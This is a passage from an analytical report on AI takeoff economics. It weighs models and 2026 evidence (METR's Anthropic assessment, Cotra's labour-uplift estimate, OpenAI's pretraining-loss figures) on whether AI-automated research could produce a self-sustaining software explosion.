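Progress then accelerates only if r × φ is above 1. If φ is at least 1, the limit rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, so it makes no difference. With r at 1.39, progress still accelerates when φ is between about 0.72 and 1, but more slowly than in the standard model. At 0.72 growth is exponential, and below that progress slows. To keep progress from slowing, the number of researchers who can usefully work together has to grow by at least 65% each time software doubles in efficiency.

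An r below 1 still rules out a software explosion in Trammell's model, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. We can't estimate φ from past data if, as Trammell thinks, a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. AI researchers might raise the coordination limit sharply when they first take over, because they can start with the same knowledge, read each other's logs immediately and skip years of training. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him.

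Companies could avoid part of the problem by making each AI researcher smarter or faster instead of adding more of them. Faster thinking shortens the part of research that has to happen in sequence, but it doesn't shorten a training run that takes weeks. This limit is similar to Ord's point about generation time, and both imply that if progress can't keep accelerating, a higher compute requirement adds more time to takeoff than the standard equation predicts.

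### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data, and that experiments would now help more. They first propose a controlled experiment to measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, instead of inferring the effect of each from published models. If most progress came from better data, a software explosion might be less likely, though AI could also produce and filter data itself.

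A second experiment would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they improve algorithms. This could measure compute's share of the credit for algorithmic progress without assuming that companies spend their money perfectly. With OpenAI's growth rates and the Cobb-Douglas correction, that share, currently estimated at 67%, would have to be below about 16% for progress to accelerate if efficiency triples each year, or below about 53% if it grows tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making the trial cheaper by using AI agents instead of human teams. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

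Trammell proposes a related test of parallel work, in which increasingly large groups of AI agents would try to improve NanoGPT's training within a fixed period. Fixing the period separates the losses from crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas over time. Researchers could see how many agents can work at once before they begin to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

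Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with far less compute than the OpenAI estimate implies. But testing a method at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as training one of them, so only a few companies could run the full experiment.

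## Whether research labour can replace experiment compute

Multiplying r by labour's share lowered the OpenAI estimate from 0.96 to 0.32. This correction is right only if the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute is exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu show that no correction is needed if the elasticity is above 1, so software progress on fixed chips accelerates whenever r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, experiments limit how much extra labour can speed up research. They also tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies, and got one value well above 1 and another near zero from the same data.

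### What companies bought as compute got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu had no direct measure of research output, so they inferred the elasticity from what companies bought. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations of one company in one year. If a company always picks the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research it wants to do, then:

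ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If the company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If it uses only about 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5.

The wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, with gaps filled from job advertisements and salary websites. The compute prices are rental rates for the chips each company probably used. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Research compute is the weakest figure because companies don't publish it. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of the estimated training compute for each company's released models. They used the same fraction for every company and year, based on a press report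 about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

In the first version of the analysis, research depends on the raw amount of compute. The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 (0.66 by a simulation method), which would make the two strong substitutes. In the second version, research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at a fixed fraction of the size of its frontier training. The estimate is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 by simulation). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

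Chance variation in the data doesn't explain the disagreement. Even with the larger errors, the 95% ranges are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, on opposite sides of 1.

The answer reverses because, relative to wages, the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-size experiment rose. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, a company's staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and the size of its training runs both grow 1,000-fold. Compute per employee rises 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so the elasticity is 2. But each frontier-size experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute, so its price relative to wages rises 100-fold. The company runs the same number of experiments with ten times the staff, so experiments per employee fall tenfold, and the elasticity measured in experiments is 0.5.

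Another problem with the second estimate is that it treats research compute as always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the result badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of their equation, as a control and as part of the research compute figure. The fit can therefore detect only whether, for a given amount of training compute, companies had fewer employees when wages were high relative to compute prices. They didn't, which in this model means no substitution, but companies in a race might have kept hiring whatever the price.

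Whitfill and Wu note that adding training compute as a control completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. This counts against the first version, but the overlap between the two compute figures also weakens this test, because the control would absorb much of the variation even if the first version were correct.

They repeated both analyses with different samples and methods. The table gives the estimated elasticities, with standard errors in brackets.

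| | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar throughout, but two of them weaken the case for substitution. The estimate from 2020 onwards is no longer clearly above 1, and a different way of calculating compute prices gives an estimate of 0.89. With an elasticity of 0.89, unlimited labour could still raise the pace of research more than 300-fold, according to the ceiling formula with equal weights. The near-zero estimate holds in every variant, but every variant also keeps the assumption about research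 compute that may produce it.

With only four companies, even the standard errors are unreliable. The companies also followed similar paths, with cheaper compute and larger training runs arriving together, so the 27 observations provide far fewer than 27 independent pieces of evidence. Compute per employee rose over the decade the data cover, whereas automation would lower it by adding enormous amounts of labour to a fixed supply of chips. Companies' past behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do under automation. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

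### How companies divide compute between experiments and final training

Later evidence contradicts the assumption that research compute is a third of training compute. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other exploratory work in 2024 as on final training runs. The ratio was about seven at Z.ai and between three and four at MiniMax. Different definitions may explain part of the conflict, because much exploratory work also consists of training models.

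An error in the ratio would not bias the elasticity if the ratio had stayed constant at each company, because the analysis uses only changes within companies. Nobody has published how the ratio changed. Denain and Wu cover only one period for each company, and their figures for final training are rough. They converted estimated operations into dollars by assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a range for how fully the companies used their chips. At MiniMax, about 40% of the final training cost comes from one video model that might have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, final training's share would be about 12% instead of 23%.

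The ratio does affect how many experiments a company can run. If only full-size tests were informative, OpenAI's exploratory budget would have covered about nine repeats of its final training in 2024, compared with a third of one under Whitfill and Wu's assumption. If tests at 1% of full size were enough, it would have covered about 900, compared with 33 under their assumption. Even 900 is few for millions of AI researchers, and the true number is probably lower because the budget also covers other work.

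Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments. In theory, a follower can learn which ideas work from the leaders' publications and models, then skip the failures. MiniMax used a larger share of its compute for final training than OpenAI did, which fits this idea, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. If the pattern held more widely, it would suggest that much of a leader's exploratory compute is used to gain information that better judgment might partly replace.

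Public figures for other companies are less detailed. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion and cites a report that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models. The breakdown groups all research and development compute together, so it doesn't show how much went to experiments.

### Improvements that need large training runs

The frontier version of the bottleneck depends on small experiments becoming less informative as a company's models grow. This would be true of scale-dependent algorithms, whose gains grow with compute, because a small test understates their gains in a large run.

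In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the past decade's progress in language models came from such algorithms. An earlier statistical study had estimated that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this figure by swapping components of a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), one at a time, for alternative or older versions and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

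Individual changes to the model and its training gave modest gains in efficiency. A newer activation function, which determines how each unit in the network responds to its input, improved efficiency by 17%. A better way of encoding word order improved it by 44%, and changes to normalisation, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range, by up to 87%. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, improved it by 67%. Different schedules for the size of those adjustments made less than 5% difference. The gains also overlapped. Four changes introduced after 2017 would have improved efficiency 3.55-fold if their separate effects had multiplied, but the measured gain was only 1.33-fold.

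Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar size, to see how each design improved with compute. The part of the error that training can remove fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's compute advantage. An older transformer without the four later changes had a similar exponent, −0.089, so those changes helped by about the same factor at every size.

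The other scale-dependent improvement was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Researchers at first followed the "Kaplan" rule, which favoured larger models. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" rule replaced it and increased both in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from published formulas rather than measuring it, and estimated a factor of 3.7 for a typical notable model of 2023 and more for larger models. It is unclear how many companies had actually followed the Kaplan rule.

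At 10^16 operations, all the improvements considered together give a gain of about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute of a notable model in 2023, the gain is 3,360-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, about 60% of the progress would therefore not have happened if training runs had stayed at 10^16 operations. The two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of the total. This share is higher than 60% because one of them, the transformer, also helps in small runs.

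The direction of this result is more certain than its size. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, with performance at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTM might also have scaled better with more careful tuning, since few researchers have studied how to scale it up. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data and left out the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

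Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the share of scale-dependent progress may be even higher. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a fixed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Two other studies found that this gain grows with compute, though they disagree widely about its size. One put it at sevenfold for 10^22 operations, and the other at 20-fold for 10^20.

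### Progress when compute stops growing

Scale-dependent algorithms could slow a software explosion even if AI researchers could run all the experiments they needed. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho points out that in existing models of an explosion, progress comes from research effort, either alone or combined with experiments. These models don't include the growth of training runs as a separate source of progress, so they may overstate how much researchers contributed. Chan and colleagues also expect r to be lower when compute is fixed or grows slowly.

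The size of the correction is hard to determine. In Forethought's comparison of progress from 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months along the path of growing compute and every 13 months at a constant 10^18 operations. These figures use the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, which extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2025, according to a summary by MIT FutureTech.

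But a company in the middle of a takeoff would have its compute fixed at the frontier rather than at 10^18 operations, and a new scale-dependent algorithm is worth far more there. If companies had always been able to train with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, replacing the LSTM with the transformer would have given them a roughly 350-fold gain at once. With fixed compute, a company loses only the automatic growth in the value of methods it already uses, so it has to discover new ones to keep improving.

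On that measure recent progress looks slow. Gundlach and colleagues' figures for 2023-size training runs imply a gain of roughly tenfold over the six years after 2017, or about 1.5-fold a year, if the transformer itself is excluded. This estimate is low because it omits better data and later stages of training, but it also shows how much progress depends on rare discoveries such as the transformer. In another illustration from Gundlach and colleagues, companies train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer at ever larger sizes. Its efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer, over which they assume a constant twofold gain.

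Scale also affects which ideas researchers notice. A method with a small advantage in a small run may look no better than a well-tuned older one. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and has described many changes that looked good in small runs but failed in large ones. Conversely, training GPT-2 to reason through problems would probably have seemed a waste of time because, as Forethought notes, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until a model occasionally succeeds. Forethought suggests that larger experiments can therefore substitute for research taste. Even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM in a 2026-size run.

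The question for takeoff is whether taste can also replace larger experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' work is some evidence that it can. In three days of experiments on eight V100 chips, a type that dates from 2017, they detected that transformers scale better than LSTMs. AI researchers could use the same method to measure how thousands of new designs scale, looking for a better exponent instead of an immediate gain. However, Gundlach and colleagues knew in advance which comparison would be interesting, and the 74-fold range in their sensitivity test shows that small runs poorly predict the size of a gain at the frontier. AI researchers might use small runs to choose candidates but still need large runs to find out which are worth adopting.

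Ho describes two other ways AI researchers might get around a fixed limit on training compute. They could find new designs that scale much better than the transformer, or a great many scale-independent improvements that add up. He suspects that both are hard, since people would otherwise have found them already, but he accepts that a huge workforce of brilliant AI researchers might succeed. The overlap between improvements in Gundlach and colleagues' tests gives reason to doubt the second route. If the combined gain from many small improvements is much less than the sum of their separate gains, a large workforce could find many of them and still make little progress.

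Better data may be the more promising route. Ho notes that models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. He suggests that an explosion might be possible just from building better environments for reinforcement learning, the tasks on which a model practises. But the benefit of better data can also depend on scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out low-quality text helped small training runs but helped less as compute grew, until using all the text was best.

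Forethought also argues that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. If each increase in compute makes new improvements possible, past progress at smaller scales is a poor guide to what researchers will find at larger ones. A software explosion that began when companies were training with 10^32 operations might draw on algorithms that have no value at 10^27. In that case, a high compute requirement would delay the start of the explosion but leave AI researchers with more to discover. No one has measured how many improvements each increase in compute makes possible, so this argument is a reason for wider uncertainty more than for expecting faster progress.

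### What would settle the question

The most useful disclosure would be how much compute each leading company used each year for experiments and for final training. Cunningham and colleagues ask for these figures broken down by area of research. The figures would replace the assumption that most weakens Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Companies could also report the sizes of their experiments and how often the results held up in full-size runs, which would show whether small experiments are becoming less informative as models grow.

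When companies increase labour and compute at the same time, records can't fully separate their effects. The randomised trial of compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill propose could separate them if it also varied labour, but the differences in labour between groups would have to be large. In the ceiling formula with equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour makes research 1.33 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, 1.41 times if it is 1 and 1.47 times if it is 2.58. No realistic trial could distinguish between these speeds. With 100 times the labour, research would be about 2, 10 and 35 times as fast, respectively. Cunningham and colleagues' survey of research managers could detect an elasticity near zero, where extra staff achieve nothing, but could not distinguish among higher values.

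The trial should also vary the size of the model the teams are trying to improve. If the same labour and compute produced much less progress on a larger model, the frontier version would be more accurate. If progress was about the same, raw compute would be the better measure, and the limit on a software explosion would be looser.

Recent growth at OpenAI provides some of the variation in labour relative to compute that a trial would need. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026, while the company's spending on compute was tripling every year. AI labour was therefore growing far faster than compute, the reverse of the pattern in Whitfill and Wu's data. If labour can replace experiments, algorithmic progress at OpenAI should have sped up considerably. However, agent use is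 only a rough guide to research labour, because agents may do much routine coding that was never holding research back.

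## What the faster AI progress of 2026 shows about the feedback loop

If AI labour adds much to research, progress should have sped up by late 2026, and estimates for two companies suggest that it did. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI reported that one measure of model quality was improving about seven times as fast as before. Both companies were also adding chips, so neither result directly shows how strong the software feedback loop would be with a fixed number of chips.

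### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's online summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

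The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that it has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's final estimate was a speedup of about two times for well-specified tasks, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

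With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so its scores track real progress better.

The result also depends on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same pace before and after it. Adding the internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. But in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user who replotted METR's graph found that a jump at Mythos followed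 by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one still matches the data quite well. A larger model could cause such a jump without any feedback.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which matter most for the feedback loop.

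Most of AI's contribution in 2026 came from speeding people up. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". AI's research judgment also improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

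A doubling was more than many forecasters had expected. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 survey in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

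### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' useful work by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this labour uplift at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

She first assumes that AI sped up only software progress. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, software had to provide all the extra growth in effective compute. Let m be the factor by which the overall pace rose and s the share of the earlier growth that came from software. Then:

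software speed-up = 1 + (m − 1)/s

If m is 2, software has to improve 3 times as fast when s is 1/2 and 2.5 times as fast when s is 2/3. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to 2 to 3 times because both the size of the acceleration and how much AI contributed to it are uncertain.

She next assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally to software progress and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function. If experiment compute stays on its old path, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

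The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months the uplift would have to be about 10, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

The table shows how much the result depends on the first two steps. Its figures rest on the assumptions that software provided half of the earlier growth and that AI caused all of the acceleration, and they omit the allowance for harder ideas. The three labour weights are Greenblatt's 0.55, Cotra's 0.5 and the 0.33 implied by OpenAI's spending. Cotra did not calculate these figures, which extend her method.

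| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Labour uplift, weight 0.55 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 1.5 (bottom of METR's interval) | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 8 |
| 1.9 (METR's central estimate) | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 23 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 4.6 | 16 | 21 | 102 |

The Cobb-Douglas assumption matters as much as the weights. In the ceiling formula with equal weights, a threefold software speed-up requires about 42 times the labour if ρ is −0.5. If ρ is −1, it is impossible with any amount of labour, because the ceiling is a factor of 2. So if labour alone had made software progress three times as fast, the lowest ceilings that sceptics propose would be wrong, but the ceiling of about six implied by the manufacturing estimate would still be possible.

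Cotra's uplift describes how much faster each researcher works. She compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else, and thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same acceleration by hiring any number of people. If AI's help works more like extra staff, it would take more of that help to produce the same acceleration.

Other evidence on the uplift is imprecise. Anthropic staff informally told METR's evaluators or their own company that they get about 12 times as much done with internal models, a figure Cotra cites in support of hers. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think an earlier Anthropic survey, which reported a factor of four, was very likely an overestimate. Kwa (2026), also at METR, instead used the company's code output: Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much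 code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with the assumptions, and AI may well write longer code than people do. A factor above two in the spring is compatible with a factor of either three or ten in the autumn.

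### More compute for experiments

Cotra's squaring step is valid only if experiment compute stayed on its previous trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did not. When AI makes researchers more productive, each extra chip for testing their ideas becomes more valuable, so a company has a strong incentive to give them more.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by K and Anthropic responds by multiplying research compute by K, software progress is multiplied by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of the post, attributes 44 of those 80 percentage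 points to AI and 36 to research compute, and leaves the other 20% of the acceleration unexplained.

METR's statement about training compute does not settle this, because training a model and testing ideas are different uses of chips. METR also foresaw no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months, as one would expect if Anthropic could shift chips to research when it needed them. Barlark quotes one researcher who reports being bottlenecked only "on ideas & compute" and another who says people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work.

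The weak point in the argument is the assumption that extra research compute costs no more per chip than the chips Anthropic already uses. A company short of chips has to take them from customers or from training. If Anthropic expanded research compute by only K^x, AI's share of the combined effect would be:

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45x)

The share is 55% when x is 1 and reaches 80% when x is about 0.3. Tadepalli calculates that Anthropic would have stopped there only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. He finds such a small adjustment hard to believe after a full year, because leading companies constantly revisit how they allocate compute. Anthropic's compute was scarce enough in 2026 that a steep rise in cost is not absurd, but he is probably right that the company reallocated some chips.

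Data could replace this reasoning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three things the company will report, and gives a snapshot of it. Testing Tadepalli's claim requires figures over time, to show whether research compute grew faster after October 2025 than before.

If he is right, the labour uplift is also much lower than Cotra's estimate. When research compute grows in proportion to labour, a software speed-up of 2 to 3 requires a labour uplift of only 2 to 3, ignoring that ideas get harder to find. That would be consistent with Kwa's lower bound and suggest that the staff's factor of 12 is too high.

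In one sense AI caused the whole 80%, including the part that came from extra compute, because Anthropic would not have moved the chips if AI had not made its researchers more productive. But a software feedback loop has to run on a fixed stock of chips, so only the 44% counts toward it. That alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.4 times the old rate.

### A late gain from reinforcement learning

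The pseudonymous AI blogger nostalgebraist has suggested a different cause, a late gain from reinforcement learning. Such a gain could make an index climb steeply for a year even if AI systems contributed nothing to the research.

Reinforcement learning can raise capability scores by enough to account for the faster progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models whose pretraining was about equally good. They scored 127 and 149, and much of the 22-point difference came from reinforcement learning. According to dprkay, METR's recent trend for Anthropic is about 29 points a year, up from about 15, so the past year's gain exceeded the earlier trend by about 14 points. If the two indices have similar scales, a gain two thirds as large as the one from GPT-4o to o3 would account for all of that excess.

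A change of method has accelerated AI progress before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning. A change of method would also fit the lower figure for all developers, because if Anthropic had gained less from reinforcement learning than its rivals and then caught up, its trend would have accelerated more than the industry's.

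The timing is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the early gains fall in METR's baseline period and make the later acceleration look smaller. For the method to explain the acceleration, most of its gains would have to have come after October 2025. A one-off gain should also fade once a company has caught up, but Anthropic's newest internal models were still on the steeper trend a year later. METR had access to data on reinforcement learning and still thought AI was the main reason for the current pace, though it accepted that other factors mattered in late 2025.

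The two explanations also overlap. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is building and checking tasks for a model to practise on, and AI agents can do a good deal of that, so an improvement in this stage of training could come from the feedback loop. But if AI mostly helped Anthropic exploit a method that still had easy gains left, the pace of progress could fall when those gains run out.

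### OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss offers a check, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A language model assigns a probability to each word fragment that might come next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

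*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), published the company's log-perplexity figures on November 22 for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. It proposed the measure as a basis for common safety limits. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

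The earlier line is unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was barely better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was far ahead of GPT-5.2.

A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that delayed scaling should be the default explanation for the faster progress. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Around March 2026 the company solved its pretraining problems and released a model, code-named Spud, that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition. A few larger training runs followed,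 each taking perhaps three or four months. If so, ordinary human research could produce the whole pattern of a long flat stretch followed by a sudden drop.

If the flat period lasted a little over three years and the steep one about nine months, log-perplexity fell by about 0.19 over four years, or slightly less than 0.05 a year. The recent rate is about seven times the flat period's rate, but only about three times this four-year average. Some of that threefold difference also comes from catching up, since a company that releases stored improvements all at once will exceed its average for a while. The test of a lasting speedup is whether loss keeps falling this fast through 2027, after OpenAI has used up its backlog.

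Pachocki's expectations fit the milder reading. According to Lorica, he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If so, AI's main effect on pretraining is still to come, although AI may have helped fix the problems that held OpenAI back.

The measurements may exaggerate the bend. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models split text into tokens. Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that the test sample is small.

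A sevenfold change in the rate of loss also did not bring a sevenfold change in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR note of December 5 on why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while broad capability indices, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output as they work on a problem. A model with much better pretraining may then score only slightly higher than one that makes better use of long reasoning. METR gave this note less review than its usual research.

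*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, shows Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic's loss also falls over time, so pretraining was improving at both companies, and reinforcement learning cannot be the only source of Anthropic's progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to limit AI development. One is that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

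Loss would fall whether the cause was AI labour, human research or larger training runs. Telling these causes apart requires knowing the training compute behind each point on the curves. If a company's loss fell faster while its training runs grew no faster than before, its software must have improved faster. Even then, the improvement could come from human researchers, as it does in gw's account of OpenAI.

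### A test of whether the loop can sustain itself

A faster pace does not show that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for that in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

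The product measures the effect of one trip around the loop, in which better software raises capability, higher capability adds to research effort, and more effort improves the software again. If the product is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and progress slows.

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1. They estimate the last term from Epoch AI's data on how scores rise with training compute. Multiplying compute by about 2.7 goes with a gain of 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so multiplying it by ten goes with a gain of about 15. They treat a gain in software efficiency as equivalent to the same gain in compute. This leaves the middle term, for which there is almost no direct evidence. The condition holds if one more index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so replacing 4.7 with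 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers more productive, but by spring 2026 Anthropic staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity. A 9% gain per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points.

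The 9% is generous for two reasons. Cunningham and colleagues doubt the fourfold figure, and they note that an uplift to human work raises research effort by less than the uplift itself, because research also needs compute. The estimate also mixes models, since the fourfold uplift comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points come from Claude Opus 4.8. But an average over the whole period could hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to grow as models improve, and think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added far more to research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

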